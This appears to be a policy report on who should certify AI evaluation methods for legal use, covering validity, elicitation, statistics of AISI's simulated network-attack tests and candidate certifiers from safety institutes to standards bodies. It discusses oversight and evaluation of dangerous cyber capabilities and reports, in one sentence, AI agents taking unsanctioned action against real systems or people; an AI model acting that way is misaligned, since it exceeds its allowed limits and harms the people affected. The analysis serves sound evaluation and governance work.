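# Who should certify that AI evaluation methods are fit for regulatory use

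## What it means to certify an evaluation method

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it hides its mistakes from a user. Each test follows an evaluation method, a repeatable procedure made up of tasks, settings, scoring rules and a way of analysing the results. Developers, universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies all write these methods. A poor method did limited damage when results were used only in research papers and product announcements. Legislators have since begun to attach duties to evaluations, so a result can affect whether a company is judged to have met its legal obligations. Someone therefore has to judge whether the method is good enough, but no body is generally recognised as the right one to do so.

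A certifier is a body that declares an evaluation method fit for regulatory use, meaning good enough for one stated legal purpose. The candidates for this role are government institutes and regulators, standards bodies, accreditors of testing laboratories, state-licensed private verifiers, independent scientific panels, and courts.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most advanced models) to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not specify which protocols qualify. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes the same pattern in the United States, where the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for documented test sets and metrics but does not prescribe what counts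 as sufficient evaluation. The paper attributes this restraint to the pace of change, since a method written into a statute would soon be out of date. Providers must therefore work out for themselves what adequate evaluation means. An Illinois law of July 2026 will require yearly outside audits of large developers by "competent" auditors from 2028, but it does not name anyone to designate those auditors, according to a survey of US legislation in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

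*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) lists how much information an evaluation must yield to count as suitable as an open research problem. Several contributors work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that a regulator who relies on benchmark scores must also consider whether those scores are valid.

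### The method, the laboratory, the evaluator and the AI system

The word "certified" can attach to four different things, and a certificate for one of them is easily mistaken for a certificate for another.

| Object | What its certificate establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation method | Results from this procedure support a stated claim well enough for a stated legal use | Whether a particular laboratory ran it properly |
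| Laboratory | The organisation is competent and impartial in a defined kind of testing | Whether the method measures what the law needs to know |
| Individual evaluator | This person can design, run and interpret evaluations of a given kind | Whether the method is sound and the employer impartial |
| AI system | This version met stated requirements under stated conditions | How later versions, or the same version in other settings, will behave |

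Accreditation is the formal recognition of a laboratory, usually under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. Older fields assess the method separately. The US Food and Drug Administration calls for data showing that an analytical procedure in drug testing suits its intended purpose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing guidance covers the validity of computer models that predict reactor accidents, including how their predictions compare with experiments. Kalkar and colleagues treat both as precedents for AI, and report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. They add that a private verifier cannot credibly certify its own staff or methods.

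A competent laboratory can run an invalid method correctly. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, comes close to being an example. AISI builds simulated company networks that a model must attack through a long chain of steps. One of them, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the equipment that controls industrial plants. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had got stuck in sections of ordinary IT, so its failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

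An accredited laboratory with trained staff and perfect records could repeat this test a hundred times, get the same failure each time, and report the results accurately. A regulator would still have no basis for concluding from that report that the model could not attack industrial equipment, and no inspection of the laboratory would reveal the mistake. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* recorded that, the following month, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

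### Validity, reliability, elicitation and fitness for use

An evaluation is reliable if whoever repeats it gets the same result. Chance variation in the model's behaviour can make it unreliable, and so can graders who disagree about what counts as success. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes that where a score decides legal compliance, graders should reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance. The proposal comes from a single-author preprint and binds no regulator, but a certifier could set a requirement of this kind and check it. Caban also points out that graders who all look at the same distorted record can agree completely about it and so reliably measure the wrong thing.

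An evaluation result is valid if it supports the claim drawn from it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) divides validity into three parts. The paper covers AI systems that judge people, such as hiring tools, but the division also applies to tests of the models themselves. Construct validity concerns whether the test measures the property it is meant to measure. Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the stated interpretation within the study's setting, once the investigator has looked for leaked answers, skewed samples and measurement artefacts. External validity concerns whether that support extends to the places, people and times in which someone will rely on the result. In April, Cooling Tower had a problem with construct validity for the claim "this model cannot attack industrial equipment",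 because the score reflected a different skill.

All three apply to a particular claim and use. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Strong agreement with ophthalmologists, together with a clinical account of what the photographs show, supports using it for detection. Using it to guide referral or treatment in a particular clinic requires further evidence, even though the software and its accuracy score are the same.

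Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. If they put in too little, the score reflects their limited effort more than the model's limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the capabilities of potential misusers. A certifier would still have to decide what counts as state of the art and which misusers to match, since a lone criminal and a state intelligence service have very different resources.

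Whether a method is fit for regulatory use depends on the legal purpose, so the same method can be fit for one purpose and unfit for another. AISI measures trends with a suite of short hacking tasks, caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and runs the models in deliberately simple supporting software. These choices keep results comparable across models but, as AISI acknowledges, understate what the models can do. That is reasonable for tracking trends, but under a law that imposes duties once a model reaches a dangerous level of skill, the same cap would let some dangerous models escape those duties.

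An evaluation may also support one conclusion better than its opposite. Mougan and colleagues compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the segment of code that contains the planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in practice, but success is only a weak sign of risk. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept failure as grounds for excusing a model from more expensive testing, but not accept success as grounds for imposing a duty. More generally, Mougan and colleagues want an evaluation to be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and rigorous as measurement. They set no pass mark for any of these criteria and leave the degree to case-by-case judgment with scientific input, so choosing a certifier largely means choosing who makes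 that judgment.

### What a certifier would examine

A certifier would begin with the claim that the evaluation is meant to support. A test might settle whether a model can take over a small, poorly defended company network without human help once it has a foothold inside, but no test can settle whether a model "is dangerous". The certifier can then ask whether the tasks represent the claim, and whether a model could pass them by some shortcut, such as having seen the answers in training. Next, it would look at how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, including the budget, the tools, the number of attempts and who did the prompting. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) sorts good practice into design, implementation, execution and documentation, which gives a rough idea of the records that a certifier would want to see.

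Three further items are easier to neglect. The error rate is how often the method would put a model on the wrong side of the legal line. The threshold is the line itself, and the certifier needs to justify where it is set. After the expiry date, or an event that triggers expiry, nobody should rely on the method until it has been reviewed again. AISI's best-known simulated attack illustrates why these items matter.

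### Ten attempts at a simulated network

AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in the April 2026 results. It averaged 22 steps, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. In the May results, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

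Suppose a law imposed extra safeguards on any model that completes this attack at least 50% of the time. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April and 6 of 10 in May, so on a plain reading the law would have covered it in May but not in April. Ten attempts are too few to support either finding. The exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true completion rates compatible with the results, runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Both ranges contain 50%. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would score 3 or fewer about 17% of the time. The two scores alone also do not establish that the newer checkpoint was better at this task, since Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37. The stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower,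 which no model had done before.

If the law counted completions and set the threshold at five out of ten, a model with a true completion rate of 30% would reach it by chance about 15% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% would fall short of it about 17% of the time.

More runs help, at a price. To tell a true rate of 30% from one of 50%, with a 5% two-sided risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard formula gives

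n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7))² ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 47 runs.

An exact test needs a couple more runs. At 100 million tokens each, 47 runs could use 4.7 billion tokens. For a model closer to the threshold, with a true rate of 40%, the same formula gives about 194 runs. If a certifier approved a protocol of ten attempts, the method could serve its legal purpose only for models far from the threshold.

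The law could also specify how to treat uncertain results. If a duty applied only when the whole 95% interval lay above 50%, a model would have to succeed in at least 9 of 10 attempts to trigger it. If the duty applied unless the whole interval lay below 50%, 2 successes would be enough. Both results for Mythos Preview would trigger the duty under the second, more cautious rule, but neither would under the first, which favours the developer. The choice between the rules depends on whether a missed danger or a needless burden is worse, which statistics cannot settle. Without instructions from the legislature on this point, a certifier would be making policy on its own.

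Even a thousand runs would only make the estimate for one simulated network more precise. AISI says its simulations have no active defenders, no defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. The networks are also small, and the attacker starts with access. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A certifier could approve the method for claims about weakly defended networks, but the method would need different tasks to support claims about hospitals or banks with working security teams.

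The score also depends on the token budget and the model version. Performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it to rise further with larger budgets, so a 50% threshold has no definite meaning until the law or the method fixes a budget. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* partly attributes a public disagreement over whether Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 to two checkpoints sharing one name. Some benchmark results came from the early, weaker checkpoint. A legal finding would have to identify the exact checkpoint.

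Some of AISI's evaluations are already becoming too easy for the strongest models. Mythos Preview completes all six of the longest tasks in AISI's short-task suite every time, even with the token cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can no longer calculate the measure it built the suite for. AISI also expects that simulations without defences will soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models. A fixed expiry date would be a crude safeguard, so it might be better for a certificate to lapse once leading models score close to the maximum.

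### Four yardsticks for comparing certifiers

Most people first look for independence in a certifier, meaning that nobody with a stake in the decision has power over the certifier. Much of this can be checked in documents, which can show who appoints and dismisses its leaders, who pays it, who controls its access to models, who can delay publication, and whether it wrote or sells the method under review. Access can be limited, for example, by shortening the time for testing. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release but gave it four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, puts the time often needed at 20 business days or more. SecureBio was testing a model rather than certifying a method,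 but a certifier that needed the developer's model to check a method would be open to the same pressure.

A certifier is captured when it serves those it judges, or a political patron, instead of the public. Capture risk, the likelihood of this happening, can be high even where the formal arrangements look clean. METR, a non-profit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of AI products. It has also disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff, and that some of its people have close personal ties to company employees. Outsiders can check for signs of capture risk, including whether staff move between the certifier and the companies, how often the certifier refuses or withdraws approval, and whether its decisions change after an election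 without new evidence. A certifier that has never refused a method may have received only good ones, so its refusal rate needs to be read alongside other reviewers' findings.

Expertise here means the ability to find a method's flaws before anyone relies on it. Job titles are weak evidence of that ability. Better evidence is whether the staff have built and run comparable evaluations, whether they can reproduce a published result, and how many flaws they caught compared with how many others found later. The work requires people who understand measurement and statistics as well as the risk in question, and such people are scarce. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in the assurance of safety-critical systems, told NPR that evaluators with the necessary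 expertise will probably have crossed paths with company staff during their careers. A rule excluding everyone with such a connection could leave a certifier with few qualified people.

Speed is the number of days a certifier takes to decide on a submitted method, and the number it takes to restrict or withdraw approval after the first credible evidence of a flaw. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between model releases at leading laboratories at about two months, and AISI had to revise its assessment of Mythos Preview within weeks because a new checkpoint arrived. A certifier that took two years to decide could be approving a test that every current model passes. If it took two years to withdraw a broken test, regulators would be bound to that test for the whole period, even if the original decision had taken only a week.

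## Government institutes and regulators as certifiers

A government could certify evaluation methods itself, through either a safety institute or a regulator. Safety institutes test advanced AI models and give advice, usually without legal power over anyone, while regulators enforce laws and can penalise those who break them.

The best argument for an institute is that it sees models before the public does. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind have also agreed to share models with AISI before deployment. On her account, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. Her article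 is an opinion piece, and she is a Google Public Policy Fellow, while AISI tests Google DeepMind's models. Early access also helps with certifying methods, because a test that distinguishes between this year's models may fail to distinguish between next year's. An institute can notice that before a regulator relies on the score.

The people who would review methods at an institute also build and run them. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes some habits that come from this work. Staff use separate tasks for elicitation and scoring, since reusing tasks inflates the result. They check automatic graders against human experts and warn against making strong claims from automated tests alone. People who have made these choices under deadline are well placed to find the weak points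 in another team's method.

Government institutes can also use classified information. A certifier can't judge whether a biology test covers the steps that matter to a weapons programme without knowing what those steps are. According to Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas of national security. They caution, however, that much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, because a test can measure harmless skills such as troubleshooting laboratory methods. Access to classified information therefore gives the state a significant advantage for only some methods.

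Thurnherr and colleagues point out that private evaluators who depend on repeat business from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable assessments. Taxpayers fund a government institute, so it has no customers to lose, and the ministers responsible for it answer to a legislature.

### What the institutes do now

AISI has published an evaluation framework called Inspect, which anyone can use, along with results from many of its tests. AISI's pilot approach to testing had three tiers. The first, automated testing, takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying result triggers one to two weeks of work that includes manual elicitation, and a serious one triggers several weeks of expert probing and sometimes studies with human participants. AISI described these tiers as unfinished and did not know how far results from a less intensive tier could replace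 those from a more intensive one. A certifier would need to establish this before certifying the less intensive tests for regulatory use.

In the same post, the AI Security Institute (AISI) judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a whole system is safe. Certifying that a method supports one narrow claim promises less, and AISI was already working towards something similar. It planned to link each capability threshold, meaning an ability that signals severe risk, to a set of evaluations, and to define in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold. It had no plan to give those definitions legal force and could not have done so alone because, as the CEPA article concedes, it has no power to impose decisions on governments or companies.

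The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST also publishes voluntary guidance on evaluation, including AI 800-2. CEPA reports that the US government has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026. Foreign regulators can hardly rely on these benchmarks because they are not allowed to see them.

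Nine governments and the European Union work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the network's first joint guidance, which members completed around a meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should define an evaluation's purpose and choose benchmarks to match, keep settings and scoring comparable, improve elicitation through repeated attempts, keep logs, and track down errors. Members plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

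An examiner could use such guidance for certification by turning each heading into something to check. Two papers by individual members come closer to what a certifier needs. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and what result would change the next step. Answering those questions nearly defines fitness for regulatory use. Canada's institute argues for openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on biological weapons or hacking. Outsiders could then check the reasoning behind a certified test, even if they could not check every question in it.

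Few governments have given such bodies authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China. Only 22% of the provisions in its dataset are in binding law. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings, and only the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The working paper counts provisions as of 30 July 2026, and the authors are still revising the dataset.

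### The AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is the main exception. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it has been able to evaluate these models itself since 2 August 2026. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. It may then evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance with the Act, if the information the Commission has requested is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

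The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal, which can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards. AISI has no comparable power when a developer declines a request.

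The Commission may also appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf. Each expert must have relevant expertise in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. An expert could meet all these conditions and still use an invalid test. The Act leaves room for rules about methods, however, because the Commission must adopt implementing acts (detailed binding rules made under a law) on how evaluations and the selection of experts will work. If those rules said how the AI Office should approve a method before using it, the EU would have a certifier for at least its own evaluations.

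Without such rules, the AI Office will still choose methods case by case. Every other provider will probably prepare for whatever method it relies on against one of them, though nobody will have examined that method for general use. The office would also be judging the quality of its own evidence in a dispute to which it is a party. That is a reason to have the method examined earlier, preferably by someone outside the enforcement team.

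### Approving a biomarker for a stated use

The FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program examines biomarkers separately from the drugs they will help to judge. A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as a protein in urine that signals kidney damage. The FDA can qualify a biomarker for a stated context of use, which specifies what it may be used to show and in what circumstances. Drug developers may then rely on it within that context without justifying it again. *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program*, by Friends of Cancer Research, describes this freedom from "repeated evidentiary review" as the program's purpose. A certifier of AI evaluations would approve an evaluation method for a legal purpose, much as the FDA qualifies a biomarker for a context of use.

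According to the FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification*, an applicant for biomarker qualification goes through three stages. The first is a letter of intent, which sets out the need, the biomarker, the context of use and the way of measuring it. If the FDA accepts the letter, the applicant may submit a qualification plan, a detailed proposal for developing the evidence. Last, the applicant submits a full package containing that evidence, and the FDA decides whether to qualify the biomarker. The FDA publishes its written determinations.

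*Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) used the FDA's own project database to measure how long the agency's biomarker program takes. AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* gives the review targets for the later stages.

| Step | Who does the work | Target | Median time recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the letter of intent | FDA | 3 months | 6 months |
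| Preparing the qualification plan | Applicant | None given | 32 months |
| Reviewing the qualification plan | FDA | 6 months | 14 months |
| Reviewing the full package | FDA | 10 months | Not recorded |

The medians come from different groups of projects, so they do not strictly add up, but together they suggest that it takes more than four years before an applicant can submit the full package. Leading AI laboratories each release a model every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a single laboratory would release about 26 models in that time. The FDA did not become quicker after it finalised its guidance in November 2020. The 12 letters of intent submitted since then took a median of 13.4 months to review.

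By July 2025 the FDA's biomarker qualification programme had accepted 61 projects and qualified eight biomarkers, the most recent in 2018. All eight had gone through an older review process, and seven had qualified before Congress formalised the programme in December 2016. About half of the accepted projects had not moved past the letter of intent. The European Medicines Agency's voluntary procedure has qualified similarly few. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counts nine since the procedure began in 2008.

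Applicants account for the largest share of the delay, spending a median of 32 months preparing a plan. Collins and colleagues note that the programme has no funding mechanism and offers little guidance on how to consult the FDA during the process. They work for Friends of Cancer Research, which campaigns to reform the programme, but the dates come from the FDA's database. An applicant who pays to validate a shared measure also helps every competitor who later uses it. Most developers instead validate a biomarker as part of the application for one drug, which helps to explain why so few use the programme. AI companies would face the same incentives if a certifier waited for them to bring it evidence about shared tests. An institute that gathered the evidence itself could avoid much of that wait.

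The hardest biomarkers to qualify are those intended as surrogate endpoints, early measures that stand in for the outcome that matters, such as survival. Only five of the 61 accepted projects involved one, and their qualification plans took a median of 47 months to prepare. The FDA has not yet qualified any of them through the programme. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities resemble surrogate endpoints. The AI Security Institute explains that it would be dangerous to test directly whether a model can help to cause large-scale harm, so testers may use proxies, which they must then validate with experts. Drug researchers can eventually compare the early measure with what happened to patients. A certifier of AI methods could not wait for equivalent data on a biological attack, so it would often have to decide on weaker evidence than the FDA demands.

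### Accrediting detection tools under the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 divides certification between a minister and a regulator. Ofcom, the communications regulator, may order an online service to use "accredited technology" to find terrorist material or child sexual abuse material. Accreditation here means that a tool has met a standard of accuracy, which differs from the accreditation of laboratories. Section 125 requires the Secretary of State to approve and publish the minimum standards, after advice from Ofcom. Ofcom, or someone it appoints, then decides whether a tool meets them. Before ordering a service to use the tool, Ofcom must separately consider whether the order is necessary and proportionate.

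Under Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), applicants would answer questions grouped by four principles, which are technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. An assessor would give each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 for anything less. Scores would be converted to a scale of 100. A tool would need at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, 60 for each principle and 60 overall.

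These rules are strict in one respect, since an applicant whose every answer had notable limitations would score only 20 and fail every threshold. The overall threshold has no effect, though, because the overall score is a weighted average of the scores on the four principles, and any tool that reaches 60 on each principle also reaches 60 overall. This is a small mistake, but a certifier of AI evaluations should look for rules that cannot change a decision.

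Under the draft, a tool is assessed on whether its developer has evaluated it thoroughly, including its false positives, and whether the results show that it suits its intended setting. The draft sets no maximum error rate. Ofcom had considered adding independent performance testing, in which it or an outside assessor would run competing tools on the same data, but in May 2026 it decided not to recommend this. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), carried out by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimated that the scheme would cost between £1.2 million and £9.3 million in its first year with independent testing, and between £233,000 and £1.8 million with the audit alone. Testers would also have needed lawful access to illegal images and a secure place to keep them.

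As a result, the scheme largely relies on evidence from the companies seeking accreditation. Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) explains that even if Ofcom told developers which test data to use, it would have no straightforward way of knowing whether they had run the tests honestly. A safety institute such as AISI, which already has staff and secure facilities for running tests, would be better able to check a method by trying it.

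The scheme is also an imperfect precedent because Ofcom accredits individual products. Cyacomb, which supplies detection tools, argued in the consultation that Ofcom should be able to accredit a general technique, such as hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Ofcom refused because it read the Act as covering specific products and feared that approving a whole technique would defeat the standards' purpose of checking that each developer has taken steps to ensure accuracy. The same problem would arise with AI evaluations. Certifying "simulated network attacks" as a general technique would give a regulator little information about any one simulation, while certifying each version separately would require a new application after every significant change. As a middle course, the feasibility study suggested accrediting one version for a fixed period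 and requiring a fresh assessment when that period ends, or earlier for any significantly updated version.

Progress has been slow. Ofcom consulted on its proposals in December 2024 and received more than 800 responses, 782 of them linked to a campaign by the Open Rights Group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its annual report*. By the end of 2025 the scheme was not operating, and Ofcom had not ordered any service to use a tool. The UK government published the final standards on 4 September 2026, almost three years after the Act became law, in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). PUBLIC estimated that setting up the scheme would take 6 to 14 months and each accreditation another 4 to 9. If Ofcom began the day the standards were published, the first tool would be accredited between July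 2027 and August 2028.

Some of that delay came from making the process publicly accountable. Ofcom had to publish its proposals, answer Cyacomb and the civil liberties groups in writing, and report to Parliament each year. None of the safety institutes' guidance has gone through anything as demanding, mainly because it isn't binding.

### Objections to a state certifier

The hardest objection to AISI as certifier is that it would often be judging its own work. It wrote Inspect, the short hacking tasks and the simulated networks that make up some of the best public evidence on AI and cyberattacks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a private verifier cannot credibly certify its own methods, and their argument is not obviously weaker for a government department. The FDA avoids this problem because it assesses biomarkers that outsiders submit. In the example with ten attempts at a simulated network,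 an institute could run the extra attempts, measure how often the protocol puts a model on the wrong side of a 50% threshold, and refuse to certify the protocol for models near that threshold. But AISI built the simulation, so another body would have to check whether it represents a real attack.

AISI's supporters can point to its openness about the limits of its own tests. Schwab and colleagues also report that, across ten evaluation runs, AISI recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An institute that publishes such embarrassing findings is not behaving like a captured body. But its staff can disclose only the flaws they have noticed, and a certifier is supposed to catch the ones they missed.

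The state could separate writing evaluations from judging them. Thurnherr and colleagues describe arrangements in which an institute pays universities or companies to develop evaluations independently. The institute could then judge evaluations it had not written. This works best where the subject is least sensitive. For methods built on classified knowledge, the institute may be the only body able to write the test, and few outsiders will have clearance to review it. In those cases another government's institute could do the review. The network already connects potential reviewers, but nobody has given its members that task, and governments would not share some secrets even with allies.

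Dependence on voluntary access is a different kind of weakness. A developer that dislikes a proposed method can refuse to supply the model needed to check it, or supply it too late. This matters less for certifying methods than for testing new products, because an institute can use public models to check whether a test separates strong models from weak ones. AISI already builds its baselines with public models. Checking elicitation does require cooperation, because testers may need a version without safeguards or permission to train the model further. AISI admits that it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to reach the limit of what a determined user could draw out. A legal right of access like the AI Office's would remove the developer's veto but would not improve elicitation.

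Governments also change the purpose of their institutes. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The international network has since dropped "safety" from its name. These changes are weak evidence that politics has corrupted the measurements, because testing continued throughout and AISI's best-known work came after its renaming. They are better evidence that ministers decide which risks get measured. An election could leave a developer facing a certified test for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, without any new finding about either risk.

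A statutory mandate would make sudden changes harder, but it would not prevent political involvement. Under the Online Safety Act, a minister makes the final decision on accuracy standards. This is reasonable because weighing missed illegal material against wrongly flagged lawful messages is a political choice. A sensible AI law would have ministers or the legislature decide, publicly and in advance, how to balance missed dangers against needless burdens. The institute would decide only whether a method can deliver the accuracy they asked for.

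Pay limits make every other weakness worse. Thurnherr and colleagues expect bureaucratic inertia to slow the building of specialist teams in government, and note that private firms often attract people with rare technical skills. AISI has nonetheless recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. According to CEPA, Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, attributes its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. All four depend on decisions that a later government could reverse. Bradley is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco. Staff who move between government and industry bring current knowledge, but some reviewers will have worked for the companies whose models a method will be used to evaluate, or may hope to. Requiring a waiting period before staff join those companies would reduce this risk but make the jobs harder to fill.

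## Standards bodies as certifiers

A standards body certifies a method by publishing it as a standard. The best-known international ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are non-governmental organisations made up of national members, such as the British Standards Institution. Their joint subcommittee SC 42 handles AI.

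A standard begins as a proposal that the national members vote on. Experts appointed by those members then write drafts in a working group and circulate them for comment, until the subcommittee puts one to a ballot. A full international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A technical specification, a lighter document for subjects still developing, needs only the two-thirds majority. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and a ballot can return a text to an earlier stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the third part of a series on AI testing, went to an eight-week vote that ended on 12 September 2025, and by the end of October it was back with the subcommittee.

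In the EU, some standards gain legal force when the European Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission first requests a standard for specific legal provisions, usually from two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. They draft the standard, open it to a public enquiry and hold a formal vote of their national members. The Commission then reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it. The standard then becomes a harmonised standard with a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume a company that follows it complies with the provisions it covers.

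The standards body and the Commission share the role of certifier, and each can stop the other. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the law and the request, but it can refuse to cite the standard. Its reviewers use a checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible and appropriate for showing compliance. "Reproducible" corresponds to reliability, and "appropriate" is the closest the checklist comes to validity. Under another item, requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. This would cause trouble for a standard on evaluating advanced models, since providers run many of the evaluations themselves and the score depends on their testers' skill at elicitation.

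### Why a standard might be the best certificate

An institute can approve a method it wrote itself, but a standard has to survive comments and votes from people who did not write it. Standards also have a wider reach than any single government. SC 42's meeting in Singapore in April 2026 was due to bring together more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). In Europe, members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt a finished European standard as a national standard without alteration, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026). Those members come from 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye.

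A shared standard also makes results comparable. AISI chose its own token cap and supporting software, and another laboratory could reasonably choose differently and get a different score for the same model. If both had to follow one standard, a regulator could compare their reports. Accreditors also need a written method to check laboratories against.

Numbered standards also help lawyers, because a contract can require testing to a standard of a given year and both sides will know which text applies. EU courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The right of access doesn't extend to drafts, or to international standards that ISO sells and the EU's Official Journal hasn't cited.

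A standard can be recognised internationally without meeting a legal requirement. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It decided that the standard was unsuitable because the two texts differed fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system, so Europe wrote its own standard.

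### What the AI testing standards contain

Some standards specify a method along with performance criteria, such as a minimum number of runs or a maximum error rate. Others specify a process: the steps a tester should take and the records to keep. The first kind could be used to certify an evaluation method for a legal threshold, but most existing AI standards are of the second kind.

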